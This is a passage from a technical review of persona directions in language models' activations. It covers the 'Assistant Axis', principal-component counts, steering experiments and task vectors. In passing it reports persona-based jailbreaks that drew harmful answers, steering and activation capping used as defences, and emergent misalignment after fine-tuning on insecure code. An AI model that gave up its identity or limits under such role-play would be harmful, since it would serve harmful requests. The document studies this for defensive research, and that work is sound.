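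The leading trait components order the traits similarly in Gemma, Qwen and Llama, which three companies trained separately. This agreement is better evidence of structure than the number of directions, because traits scattered without structure in each model would have no reason to be ordered the same way. Some of the agreement must come from the text, since an *erudite* answer uses long words whichever model writes it, but the pattern isn't an accident of one network.

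The hypothesis's strongest claim, that a model's position in the space specifies its dispositions, has the least support. The 30% of the variance that the threshold leaves out could matter a lot for behaviour, as the angel and the demon showed for a single axis. In Xu's data, straight-line distances between personas ordered only about 62% of the behavioural triplets correctly, even with enough components to cover 99% of the variance. Those models were much smaller, but a handful of coordinates may not predict behaviour any better than those few hundred did.

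A direct test would be to rebuild each role's vector from its first few coordinates and add it to the hidden states of a model with no role prompt. Judges could then compare the model's answers with those it gives when told to play the role. If eight coordinates were enough to make Qwen answer as a recognisable demon, and different values of the same eight made it answer as a recognisable angel, that would be much stronger evidence for the claim than a share of variance.

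## Testing whether one axis dominates

Even if describing a role in Qwen takes eight coordinates, one could matter far more than the other seven. Lu and colleagues make a claim of this kind in the abstract of their preprint, where they call the leading component of persona space an "Assistant Axis" that captures how far a model is operating as its default Assistant.

The first component always explains at least as much variance as any other, so ranking first doesn't show that an axis dominates. A dominant axis should explain much more variance than the second component, and it should also appear in other models and with other lists of roles. Its label also has to be correct, because a large and reliable component could separate roles by writing style, for example, rather than by their similarity to the Assistant.

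### How far the first component exceeds the second

Lu and colleagues plot the variance along each role component, but in the text they give only the number of components needed to reach 70% of the variance, not the first component's share. These counts set limits on that share. Gemma needs four components to reach 70%, and the first is the largest, so it must account for at least a quarter of 70%, or 17.5%. The same reasoning gives at least 8.8% in Qwen and 3.7% in Llama. The share must also be below 70% in every model, or one component would have been enough.

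These limits are too wide to show whether one axis dominates. Llama's count of 19 is consistent with 19 equal components and no main axis, but also with a first component that explains 65% of the variance and a long tail of small ones. *Persona corruption and role miscasting in emergent misalignment*, a post that compares ordinary models with misaligned versions of them, reports that the leading components in its plots together explain 40% to 85% of the variance in the ordinary models. The first component alone could explain much less.

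Comparing the first two eigenvalues also requires allowing for chance in the choice of roles. If the roles are a random sample from a normal distribution, an eigenvalue λ estimated from n roles has a standard error of roughly λ√(2/n), which is 8.5% of λ for 275 roles. A first eigenvalue 10% larger than the second could easily be due to the particular roles chosen, but one twice as large almost certainly couldn't. Many roles have both "fully" and "somewhat" vectors in Lu's matrices, which could widen the gap further without any change in the roles.

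Agreement between models is indirect evidence of a gap between the variances of the first two components. When two components have nearly equal variance, small differences between models can rotate them within their plane, so each model's first component is a different mixture of the two. If two models' mixtures were 30 degrees apart, the roles' positions on them would correlate at about 0.87, the cosine of 30 degrees. The correlations between models' first components were all above 0.92, which corresponds to angles of about 23 degrees or less. Three models would be unlikely to agree this closely if the first two components were nearly tied in any of them. This agreement doesn't show how large the gap is, but it makes nineteen equal components in Llama implausible.

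### Whether it recurs in other models and with other lists

The later components are less similar across models. Qwen and Llama have similar second components, but Gemma's correlates below 0.61 with either of them, and the third components differ even more. So only the first component clearly recurs in all three models. In its summary of the research, Anthropic suggests that this recurrence reflects something general about how language models organise characters.

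A fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, doesn't fit this pattern. Lu and colleagues report in an appendix that its first component did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest, and that the default activation did not lie at one end of it. Llama 3.1 70B is the same size as Llama 3.3 70B and belongs to the same family, so a fairly modest change in training may be enough to change what the first component represents. The Assistant-like direction could still be present in Llama 3.1 as the second component, or as a mixture of the first two. Comparing the Assistant Axis with each of the first few components would show whether it is.

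Lu's team sensibly recommends computing the Assistant Axis directly in each new model instead of relying on the first component. In the abstract of the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, they no longer call the axis the leading component, as they did in the preprint's abstract, and write only that they found it in the models' activation space. They may have cut the phrase for length, but the evidence supports the shorter claim better.

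Agreement between models is no evidence about the list of roles, because every model received the same 275. The list matters because the variance along a contrast between two groups depends on their sizes. If a fraction f of the roles belongs to one group, and the two groups' averages lie a distance D apart, the contrast contributes

variance = f(1 − f)D²

With equal groups, this variance is 0.25D². If only a tenth of the roles were theatrical characters, it would be 0.09D², or 64% less. Ignoring variation within the groups, any second component with more than 36% of the first one's original variance would then become the largest. A study of office assistants and a study of fantasy characters could therefore find different main axes in the same model.

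The 240 traits partly address this worry because they are a separate list with a different kind of prompt. The first trait component correlates above 0.81 between every pair of models. In Gemma and Qwen, it runs from *calm* and *methodical* to *edgy* and *mercurial*. In Llama, it runs from *diplomatic* and *supportive* to *petty* and *bitter*, which Lu and colleagues interpret as agreeable versus antagonistic. In all three models, the qualities expected of an assistant lie at one end. But Claude Sonnet 4 helped write both lists, so they may reflect the same assumptions about what characters are like. The cosine between the first role component and the first trait component of the same model would show how closely the two directions align.

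A small replication in *Persona Explorer* (Demir, 2026), a five-week course project, adds modest support. It used sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a combination of features that are easier to interpret. Assistant-like roles again lay at one end of the first component, and roles that call for heavy role-play lay at the other.

Testing larger and newer kinds of model is more important. Lu's three main models are all dense, meaning every token uses the whole network, and none ran as a reasoning model, because the team switched off Qwen's thinking mode. The team recommends repeating the work on frontier models, reasoning models and mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only part of the network. Two studies from earlier sections used some of these kinds of model but did not run the same test. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* used a mixture-of-experts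 model, Qwen3-235B, but counted directions without labelling them. Herrmann and colleagues used reasoning models, but their personas were stages of problem-solving rather than characters.

### Where the default Assistant lies

If the first component measures similarity to the Assistant, the default Assistant should lie at one end of it. Lu and colleagues checked this by scaling each component so that the role with the lowest position was at 0 and the role with the highest was at 1. The default Assistant was 0.03 from the nearer end of the first component, and between 0.27 and 0.50 (the midpoint) from the nearer end of the other nine components they tested. These figures are presumably for Llama 3.3 70B, the model in the accompanying histograms.

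A point placed on the scale at random would have a 6% chance of landing within 0.03 of an end. If the team had searched all ten components for an extreme default, they would have had a 46% chance of finding at least one. But they had already chosen the first component based on the names of the roles at its ends, so the 6% figure is more relevant. The true chance is probably lower, because most roles lie nearer the middle.

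The team also compared the default activation with each full role vector. If similarity to the default depended mostly on the first component, the roles at its ends should also be the most and least similar to the default.

| Model | Assistant end of the first component | Most similar to the default | Opposite end of the first component | Least similar to the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | engineer, analyst, researcher, examiner, forecaster | generalist, witness, specialist, synthesizer, summarizer | bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet, romantic | fool, zealot, poet, hoarder, narcissist |
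| Qwen 3 32B | evaluator, examiner, reviewer, analyst, consultant | interpreter, generalist, facilitator, collaborator, moderator | bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile, actor | poet, leviathan, pirate, comedian, eldritch |
| Llama 3.3 70B | interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer, consultant | generalist, interpreter, synthesizer, teacher, reviewer | ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard | procrastinator, fool, hoarder, narcissist, zealot |

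Only *interpreter* and *reviewer*, both in Llama, appear in both lists for the same end. Each list shows only five of the 275 roles, and two strongly related rankings can easily have different top fives. The second component may explain some of the differences. In Llama, *fool* and *procrastinator* lie at one end of it and *synthesizer* at the other, so a role's similarity to the default seems to depend on this component as well, and roles such as *ghost* and *procrastinator* are unlike the Assistant in different ways.

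### Why the Assistant Axis need not match the first component

The Assistant Axis and the first component come from different calculations. Let a be the average default activation and r̄ the average of the role vectors. The axis is

A = a − r̄

Each role's shift is its vector minus a, so the average shift is r̄ − a, which is −A. The Assistant Axis is therefore the average shift with its sign reversed, and centring removes this average before the principal component analysis. Centring leaves each role's vector minus r̄, which doesn't contain a, so the principal components don't depend on where the default Assistant lies.

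The toy roles from the first section show that the Assistant Axis and the first component can vary independently. The roles' average shift is (10, 0), so their Assistant Axis is (−10, 0), while their first component is the rising diagonal. The absolute cosine between them is 0.71. With the roles' activations unchanged, the axis would lie exactly along the first component if the default state were at (20, 10), and at right angles to it if the default were at (0, 10). The eigenvalues would be 9 and 1 in every case.

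So any alignment in real models is an empirical finding. Lu and colleagues found a cosine between the axis and the first component above 0.71 at the middle layer of each of their three main models, and above 0.60 at every layer. Squaring the cosine gives the share of the axis's squared length that lies along the component, which is about half at 0.71 and 36% at 0.60. The toy roles also have a cosine of 0.71, and there the other half lies along the second component.

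The Assistant Axis's cosine of 0.71 with the first component is better compared with the cosines of typical roles than with the 0.015 or so typical of two random directions in 4,608 dimensions, which is too easy a baseline. The average squared cosine between the centred role vectors and the first component, with longer vectors counting for more, equals that component's share of the variance. If the share is 20%, a typical role has a cosine of about 0.45 and the Assistant Axis stands out, but if it is 50%, a typical role is as well aligned with the component as the Assistant Axis is. Because the share is missing, we can't tell whether the Assistant Axis is unusually well aligned.

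Some of the alignment may also come from the study's design. The team computed the Assistant Axis from only the "fully" vectors but ran the principal component analysis on both the "fully" and "somewhat" vectors, and the gap between the two groups probably adds variance roughly along the axis. Recomputing the first component from the "fully" vectors alone would show how much of the cosine similarity depends on including the "somewhat" vectors.

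The half of the axis that lies off the first component could be spread over the other role components, or it could lie outside persona space. The latter could happen if every role prompt moved the state by the same amount in the same direction simply because it assigned a character. The roles would not differ along that direction, so it would add nothing to the centred spectrum, but it would still be part of the difference between every role and the default.

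### Other readings of the first component

Anthropic says the end of the component furthest from the Assistant has "either fantastical or un-Assistant-like characters". Fantasy alone is a poor label for the characters in the table above. Llama's list has a ghost, a wraith and a leviathan, but all five of Qwen's characters could be human, and so could Gemma's. (An appendix table assigns Gemma's five to its base version and lists *wind* and *wraith* for the chat version, so Qwen is the clearer case.) An exile, an actor and a ghost may share a way of talking.

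That suggests the axis may track style, with dramatic, figurative prose at one end and plain explanation at the other. Several results fit this reading. In Qwen, the trait vectors that point towards the Assistant end include *transparent* and *grounded*, while *enigmatic* and *dramatic* point away from it. In simulated conversations, requests for writing in a particular voice, such as a rougher and more ironic one, moved the model away from the Assistant end. A model that rewrites a paragraph on request is arguably still acting as an assistant, but the text it produces is in a different voice.

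The position along the axis also follows the latest request closely. Lu and colleagues used embeddings of 15,000 user messages (vectors that summarise a text's meaning) to predict where the next response would lie. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in that position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since the previous response. In one conversation, they told Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information. The model's position fell when the user asked about the broker's background and rose when the user asked how to research investments, although its assigned role stayed the same.

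The end of that conversation is harder to explain by style. After enough requests for explanations, Qwen's position returned to the Assistant range. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered unethical questions earlier. This is a single conversation, and the passport request may have been easier to refuse, but a direction that tracked only prose style would have no obvious connection with refusals.

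Steering gives better evidence. When Lu's team told Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name, it answered Qwen. When they steered it moderately away from the Assistant, it said in ordinary professional prose that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. Its identity changed before its style did, and only stronger steering produced a coder who prayed to "the god of the code".

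Whether the model calls itself an AI explains only some of the evidence about the first component. It fits that example, and it explains why models still identify as an AI when they play lawyers and debuggers, the roles near the Assistant end. But it doesn't explain why the first trait component contrasts qualities such as calm and irritability, or why steering base models towards the Assistant brought out therapists and consultants rather than machines. The role *robot* is also not among the top five at the Assistant end of the first component in any model, though it is among the extremes of the third component in both Qwen and Llama.

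The component most likely mixes style with identity because the two go together in the list of roles. Its ghosts, for example, rarely write plainly. A researcher could separate style from identity with four groups of roles: plainly spoken AIs, theatrical AIs, plainly spoken humans and theatrical humans. Both plainly spoken groups would lie near the default Assistant if the first component tracked style, while both groups of AIs would if it tracked self-identification. The result could well be somewhere in between, and the distances would then show how much each contributes.

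### The direction that six occupations share

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues separately measured what roles have in common, using six occupational vectors. Each vector is a shift from the default prompt, and the team calls their average the shared direction. It corresponds to Lu's Assistant Axis, but for a different set of roles and with the opposite sign. Nobody has compared the two teams' directions in the same model, so it is unknown whether they match. Sampedro Mazon's team suggests making that comparison.

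At temperature 1, between 36% and 76% of a role vector's squared length lay along the shared direction in Qwen2.5-7B, and between 65% and 84% in Llama-3.1-8B. The baseline for these figures isn't zero, because each vector is itself part of the average. For six vectors of equal length with the same cosine c between every pair,

shared part of the squared length = (1 + 5c)/6

Six vectors at right angles to each other would still have a shared part of 17%. The lowest figure, 36%, corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.23 between two vectors, and the highest, 84%, corresponds to 0.81.

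The team found that the shared direction is nearly the same at every sampling temperature. Answer length can't explain it, and neither can the common instruction about format, since the default prompt also contains that instruction. They say the direction is consistent with a general shift that comes with adopting any role, but they don't claim to have identified it.

One direction dominates these vectors until their average is removed. In Llama, the vectors for the corporate lawyer and the law professor were 37 degrees apart before the team subtracted the average of the six, and 75.5 degrees apart afterwards. The angle between the general professor and the law professor rose from 42 to 84 degrees. The team had chosen these pairs for their similarity, yet even they ended up almost at right angles. The uncentred spectrum for these roles would therefore show one very large component, but the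 centred spectrum need not have a main axis.

To find out which part affects behaviour, the team added each to Qwen's activations while the model wrote answers with no role prompt. They counted an answer as a success if a judge scored it as coherent and fully in the intended role.

| What the team added to Qwen | Gain in success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Whole role vector | 22.8 |
| Role-specific part | 16.9 |
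| Shared part | 4.4 |
| Random direction | 2.4 |

Without steering, 9.3% of answers succeeded. The gain from the random direction was not distinguishable from zero, so most of the shared part's effect could come from disturbing the model in any direction. The team injected the shared part at a size about 14% larger on average than the role-specific part, so weaker steering can't explain its smaller effect. The gain from the role-specific part varied widely by role, from 3.3 to 50 points, while the shared part never added more than 8.9.

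The shared direction might still make the model more willing to drop its identity as an AI, which the success rate doesn't measure. Success in this experiment means sounding like a specific role, such as a lawyer or a cashier, and a direction common to all six roles can't distinguish them. The experiment does show that a component can make up much of a vector's length but contribute little to a given behaviour. The team ran it only on Qwen at temperature 1.

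### Steering along the axis and along the first component

Lu and colleagues measured the more general effect using 50 roles near the Assistant end. They gave each model four prompts per role and asked questions such as "Who are you?" As they steered the models away from the Assistant, all three became more likely to claim another identity. Qwen tended to invent a human life, Gemma tended to give non-human names, and Llama did both about equally often.

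They also steered towards the Assistant while giving the models 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks. Without steering, the jailbreaks produced harmful responses in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions came without a jailbreak. Steering significantly reduced harmful responses, and the models usually still answered, but with something harmless.

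In Appendix G, the team repeated these experiments with the first role component in place of the Assistant Axis:

| Experiment | Result with the first component, compared with the Assistant Axis |
|---|---|
| Steering away from the Assistant | Similar, but Qwen more often claimed human experiences and less often turned mystical |
| Steering towards the Assistant during jailbreaks | Similar, with less nonsense from Qwen at high strengths |
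| Tracking drift in long conversations | Similar, with most drift in talk about philosophy or therapy |
| Setting a floor on the position (activation capping) | Less effective at reducing harmful responses in Qwen and Llama |
| Steering the base version of Llama 3.1 70B | Ambiguous, because the component did not clearly track the Assistant |

The main text says that the Assistant Axis and the first component work equally well for the team's interventions, but the appendix contradicts this for capping. The capping runs with the first component used faster software that lowered scores by 2% to 3%, so the team compares the settings only relative to one another. The team still concludes that the first component is worse at preventing jailbreaks.

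Half of the Assistant Axis lies off the first component. If that half had no effect, a push along the axis would move the state only about 0.71 times as far along the first component as an equally long push directly along it, and the first component should work better. But the axis does about as well in most experiments and better in capping. The off-component half therefore probably contributes something, though the two sets of capping runs also differed in their best layers and thresholds.

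### What variance says about causal effect

Variance measures how far roles spread out along a direction. The effect of a direction on behaviour also depends on how strongly the later layers respond to it, and nothing in the spectrum measures that. For a small change d in the hidden state, the change in some behavioural score is approximately

change in score = g · d

where g is the gradient, a vector that gives the score's sensitivity to each entry of the hidden state.

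The toy roles have a variance of 9 along the first component and 1 along the second. If a score for harmful answers rises by 0.1 for each unit along the first component and by 1 for each unit along the second, the first component contributes 9 × 0.1² = 0.09 to the score's variance and the second contributes 1 × 1² = 1. The first component therefore has 90% of the variance among roles but accounts for only about 8% of the score's variance.

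Results from real models are similar but less extreme. Lu and colleagues report correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 between position on the Assistant Axis and the rate of harmful answers, so position accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. The shared direction took up more of each occupational vector in Llama-3.1-8B than in Qwen2.5-7B, yet steering Llama with the whole vectors produced a gain of only 7 points at temperature 0 and one indistinguishable from zero at higher temperatures. A vector for answering in French, which Sampedro Mazon and colleagues built as a control, produced no coherent French in Llama at any strength, while in Qwen 76.7% of answers were in clean French. A model can evidently have stable, well-separated directions that are of little use for steering it, at least with this method.

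Steering supports a causal role for the Assistant Axis in the behaviours Lu's team measured. It doesn't show that the axis has more influence than other directions in persona space, because the team interpreted the other components from the roles and traits that align with them. The team says steering experiments would be needed to understand those components better. Testing for dominance would also require steering along the second, third and later components, and along random directions within persona space.

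Such a comparison would need pushes scaled in two ways. Pushing the hidden state the same distance along each component shows which direction the model is most sensitive to. But a distance that is typical for roles on the first component may be far outside the range of any role on the tenth, and the output could degrade for that reason alone. Pushing by one standard deviation of the roles' positions on each component stays within the range that real roles cover, so it shows how much each component contributes to the differences between roles.

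The choice of behaviour to measure matters as much as the dose. Lu's team measured whether models gave up their identity and whether they obeyed harmful personas, behaviours one would expect an Assistant direction to control. The second component in Qwen and Llama, which separates hives from individuals, might barely affect either behaviour but strongly affect whether the model speaks as "we" or "I". The components' ranking by causal effect could therefore differ between behaviours, even though their ranking by variance stays the same.

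## How the count changes with layer, model size and training

Lu and colleagues took their 70% counts from the middle layer of three finished chat models. The count could be different at another layer, in a smaller model or at an earlier stage of training. There is some evidence on layers, but much less on model size and training.

### Comparing layers fairly

A fair comparison between layers uses the same prompts, questions and token positions at every layer, and subtracts each layer's mean from the vectors at that layer.

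The measure also shouldn't depend on the size of the activations. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the vectors usually get longer with depth. Doubling the length of every vector quadruples every eigenvalue, but the participation ratio and the 70% count stay the same because they depend only on shares of the variance. A rule such as "count every component with a variance above 1" would give a higher count in later layers just because the vectors there are longer.

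Uneven growth in variance can lower the participation ratio even when no direction shrinks. Suppose roles vary along 20 directions at one layer, with a variance of 1 in each, and a later layer adds a new direction with a variance of 20. The ratio falls from 20 to 1,600/420, or 3.8, even though the original 20 variances are unchanged. A lower ratio at a later layer therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost any distinctions between roles. Publishing the eigenvalues for each layer would show whether some directions had shrunk or others had grown.

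Using a limited number of roles also makes layers look more alike, because it lowers high ratios more than low ones. By the rule from Chun and colleagues, two layers with true ratios of 50 and 500 would appear to differ by a factor of about seven instead of ten when measured with 1,000 roles.

The token position matters more at some layers than at others. At the final token of a prompt, the hidden state in the first layers mostly reflects the token itself, because attention has brought in little else yet. At the last layer, the hidden state at that token determines the first word of the answer. Differences in the first and last layers may therefore have little to do with the persona.

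### Ninety-four layers of Qwen3-235B

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports the participation ratio for 1,000 personas after every layer of Qwen3-235B. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as code with security holes, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. One explanation is that the training moves the Assistant towards a darker character and leaves the model's other characters intact. The paper proposes that the model also becomes worse at telling characters apart, which it calls persona-model collapse. The participation ratio suits this question because a shift common to all the personas doesn't change it.

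At the final layer, the ratio of the version fine-tuned on insecure code was 10.5% below the original model's. This drop was about 7 percentage points larger than the secure-code version's, so the secure version was about 3.5% below the original. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two fine-tuned versions differed by only 0.52 points. The paper reports these changes relative to the original model and shows the ratios themselves only as curves. If the original ratio at the final layer were 20, a 10.5% drop would be a loss of about two dimensions.

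The secure version is a useful control because fine-tuning damaged it too. Its answers to open-ended questions were slightly less coherent than the insecure version's, but it scored 82.1 out of 100 for alignment, compared with 61.0 for the insecure version and 93.1 for the original. So general damage probably doesn't explain why the insecure version lost more dimensions.

Chance is a more serious concern, because the researchers trained each version only once. A second run on the same insecure code would end with different weights, and nobody knows how much its ratio would differ from the first run's. The paper gives an interval for each layer, but the intervals come from 60 random draws of 800 personas with the three models held fixed. The researchers acknowledge that these intervals don't cover variation between training runs.

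The intervals also understate the uncertainty about personas. For a statistic that behaves roughly like an average, subsets of 80% drawn without replacement vary only half as much as fresh samples of 1,000 personas would. Each interval also applies to one layer and does not account for the chance that at least one of 94 layers would show a large gap.

Three training runs for each type of code would be a reasonable minimum. If the type of code made no difference, all three insecure runs would fall below all three secure runs only one time in 20.

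Even if the drop at the final layer is real, it doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost distinctions between personas. The earlier example spectrum has one eigenvalue of 50, one of 10, two of 5 and thirty of 1. Raising the largest to 57 lowers the participation ratio by 10.5%, even though the other 33 eigenvalues stay the same. The only change would be that the personas lie about 7% further apart along one direction.

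The paper's questionnaire results fit both readings. The researchers had four model families rate moral statements while playing 100 personas. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the models chose the ends of the rating scale more often, and the spread between the personas' average ratings grew by 37% to 112%, depending on the family. Stretching the personas along one main direction could cause this. But repeated answers from the same persona also became less consistent, more so than after fine-tuning on secure code, which fits collapse better.

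A third possibility is that the final layer reflects how the model is about to begin its answer. The researchers also fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, and both of its fine-tuned versions answered most open-ended questions with code. If the insecure version of Qwen3 leaned towards code for some personas and prose for others, the two groups would separate along one strong direction at the final layer. The ratio would then fall even if the model represented the personas as well as before. Comparing the first words each version predicts for the 1,000 personas would test this.

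### A steady count with changing directions

Xu and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of about 2,000 personas at three layers, using two methods:

| Model | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21–22 | 22–23 | 20–21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18–19 | 19–20 | 17–18 |
| Mistral-7B | 15–16 | 16–17 | 15 |

With either method, each model's estimate changes by at most two dimensions. This is good evidence that the number is fairly steady through the middle layers of these networks (Qwen has 28 layers and the other two have 32). It isn't evidence about the first or last few layers, where the Qwen3-235B study found its largest effect. The two measures could also give different estimates at the same layer, because stretching the personas along one direction lowers the participation ratio but not the intrinsic dimension.

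The directions can change from layer to layer even when their count stays steady. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, computed vectors for six traits, including *evil*, *humorous* and *passionate*, and compared each vector's direction across layers. The directions changed gradually at first, then sharply at one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B), and hardly at all after that.

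In each model, three of that layer's attention heads (the parallel units in its attention part) contributed most to the trait vectors. Steering any of these heads made the model express the traits more strongly. Each head can write to 128 directions in these models, so the three together could write to up to 384.

If the layer rotated every trait vector in the same way, the spectrum wouldn't change, which would fit the steady estimates in the table. Six traits are too few to tell whether this happens. Either way, the sharp change makes it harder to compare models at a single layer. Xu and colleagues chose layer 16 for their main analysis of both Llama and Qwen, but that layer comes after the change in Llama and before it in Qwen.

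Choosing layers at the same relative depth wouldn't solve this, because the change comes 44% of the way through Llama and 71% of the way through Qwen. It would be better to report every layer, or at least to choose layers on the same side of the change.

The timing may also help explain why Sampedro Mazon and colleagues' vectors steered Llama poorly and Qwen much better. They took the Llama vectors from layer 12, shortly before the change, and the Qwen vectors from layers 19 to 21. This is only a guess, since the two models differ in many other ways.

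Malik and ElSherief tested whether personas keep the same order along the leading components from layer to layer. For the first three components, the average rank correlation between layers was 0.88, 0.89 and 0.82 in Llama3-8B, and 0.82, 0.60 and 0.59 in Qwen2.5-7B. So the order was fairly stable along all three components in Llama, but only along the first in Qwen.

These correlations come from six personas, such as one that uses emojis and one that refuses to answer. The comparison uses absolute values because the sign of a component is arbitrary. Six personas in random order would give an average absolute correlation a little under 0.4, so Qwen's 0.59 is only about 0.2 above chance. Centring six personas leaves at most five directions, so the experiment also can't show whether the number of directions changes with depth.

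In *ORPP*, Duan, Tang and colleagues (2025) developed a way to write role prompts automatically. They plotted a model's hidden states on difficult science questions with and without role prompts. The two groups drifted apart in the early layers, formed separate clusters in the middle layers and partly merged in the deepest layers. The researchers suggest that role prompts lead the model to interpret questions differently and so to produce innovative lines of thought.

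The plots can't support a conclusion that strong. A simpler explanation for the merging is that the model is answering the same questions in both conditions, so by the last layers it is often about to produce similar words. The plots also use t-SNE, a method that keeps close neighbours together on a flat page but distorts larger distances, so the width of a gap has no clear meaning.

The plots compare hidden states with a role to hidden states without one. That difference lies mostly along the direction that roles share, which a centred count leaves out, so the two clusters could merge completely while the number of directions along which roles differ increased.

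### Does a larger model use more directions?

In the results of Lu and colleagues, the 70% count rises with model size, from 4 at 27 billion parameters to 8 at 32 billion and 19 at 70 billion. Three models are too few to show that larger models represent characters in more ways, because three counts unrelated to size would still rise with it one time in six by chance.

The increases also don't match the differences in size very well. Qwen has only 19% more parameters than Gemma but twice the count. Llama has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen and 2.4 times the count. The trait counts from the same models show a much weaker trend.

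Three companies made these models, and differences in training data, width or post-training could affect the count. The number of role vectors is a less likely cause, because Llama has the fewest and a smaller collection tends to lower the count. Differences in noise could matter more, since the filter may have left the models with different numbers of responses per vector.

Models of about the same size can also differ a lot. Xu and colleagues found five or six more dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B than in Mistral-7B at each of the three layers. With Malik and ElSherief's classifier method, the count for a single persona at layer 20 was 18 to 23 directions in Llama3-8B and 26 to 36 in Qwen2.5-7B, whereas Xu's measure gave Qwen fewer dimensions than Llama. Because models of similar size differ this much, a trend across three families is weak evidence about the effect of size.

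Lu's team also studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same size and width as Llama 3.3 70B. Computing the 70% count for Llama 3.1 would take little work and give a useful comparison. If the count were 8, for example, we would know that training alone can produce a difference as large as the one between Qwen and Llama.

In two larger models, gemma-3-12b-it and Qwen3-30B-A3B, Izawa and colleagues found heads that control traits in several attention layers instead of one. They suggest that greater capacity lets a model spread such functions more widely, but they note that both models also differ from the smaller ones in architecture. Spreading a function over more layers also doesn't necessarily increase the number of directions it uses.

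A better test would use one family of models. Alibaba's Qwen3 family has six dense models, whose dimensions appear in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* and the models' configurations:

| Model | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 2,048 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 2,560 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 5,120 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 5,120 |

Comparing the 4B and 8B models could help isolate the effect of width, since they have the same number of layers but different widths. The 14B and 32B models could do the same for depth, since they have the same width but different numbers of layers. A count that rose with each increase in model size would also be unlikely to arise by chance, because six unrelated counts would be in increasing order only one time in 720.

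All six models would get the same roles, wordings and questions, with thinking mode off. The smallest would probably fail to play some of the roles, so the researcher should keep only the roles that every model can play and use the same number of responses for each. Otherwise the small models would have fewer vectors, which would lower the count, and noisier ones, which would raise it.

The researcher should measure the count at every layer, both on each model's own responses and on a fixed set of responses given to all six models. If the count rises with model size only on the models' own responses, this might just mean that larger models write in more varied ways. If it also rises on the fixed responses, the larger models are representing the same text along more directions.

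Post-training would still complicate the comparison between model sizes, because Alibaba trained the smaller models partly on the outputs of larger ones. Repeating the fixed-text measurement on the base versions that Alibaba has released would show whether this affects the count.

### Before and after post-training

Lu and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, which have the same architecture and size. On the chat version's responses, the cosine similarity between the two versions' principal components was 0.93 for the first, 0.87 for the second and 0.83 for the third.

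The two sets of directions probably match better as a whole than these cosines indicate, because components with similar variances can easily rotate within the plane they span. Squaring and averaging the three cosines shows that at least 77% of the squared length of the chat version's three directions lies in the space spanned by the base version's three.

The team also reports a cosine above 0.99 between the two versions' vectors for every role. This may mean very little, because a role vector is an average activation and most of it may be common to all roles. If the common part were the same in both versions and ten times as long as the part specific to the role, the cosine would be 100/101, or 0.99, even if the specific parts were at right angles to each other. To compare what is specific to each role, the team would have to subtract each version's average role vector first.

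The main limitation is that both versions read the same text, so writing style could explain part of the match. The text could also explain why the default Assistant lies at one end of the base version's first component. The result shows that the base version can distinguish these responses along much the same directions as the chat version, but not that it would use those directions to produce characters of its own.

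When Lu's team steered base models towards the Assistant, consultants and other helpful characters appeared in the models' text and spiritual characters became rarer. The base models wrote this text themselves, so shared text can't explain the effect. It seems likely that pre-training already gives the Assistant direction part of its meaning. But the experiment covers only that direction, so it doesn't show how many directions a base model uses.

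The cosines don't determine the count either. Two versions of a model can have the same first three directions but very different shares of variance along them, so one could need four components to reach 70% of the variance and the other ten. Post-training could therefore change the count a good deal without changing what the leading components represent.

Researchers should also run both versions on responses that the base version wrote, to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the model. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, but it can continue a transcript that begins "The following is an interview with a pirate". If the chat version's components on its own responses still matched the base version's components on its own responses, identical text couldn't explain the match. Similar style could still contribute, since both versions might give the pirate the same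 vocabulary.

A simpler check, which needs no new responses, is to average the token vectors that enter Gemma's first layer and run the same principal component analysis on those averages. These vectors represent the words of a response without their context. If the roles are arranged along the first component much as they are at the middle layer, word choice alone could account for much of the match between the base and chat versions.

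## Repeating the measurement on in-context tasks

A prompt can set a model's task through examples, without describing it. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model will usually answer "Yellow". Researchers call this in-context learning. The examples change the hidden state at the final arrow through attention, just as a system prompt changes the hidden states of later tokens, so the method for counting the directions associated with roles can also be applied to tasks.

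### Extracting a task from its examples

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave a model several examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and recorded the hidden state at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the arrow's hidden state at that layer with the recorded one, which they call a task vector. They used a dummy query because a state recorded on "Corn →" might already contain the answer, "yellow", and the test would then show only that they had copied it.

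The team used 18 tasks, including giving the next letter of the alphabet, translating from French and naming a country's capital. With the task vector, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples, compared with 10% to 20% with neither the vector nor the examples. The vector could also override examples of a different task. When the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list and the vector came from a prompt about picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time.

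In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) built their vectors from the outputs of attention heads instead of whole hidden states. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task. Then they ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which show no consistent rule. They replaced one head's output at a time with its average and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, they chose the ten heads with the largest effect across tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task.

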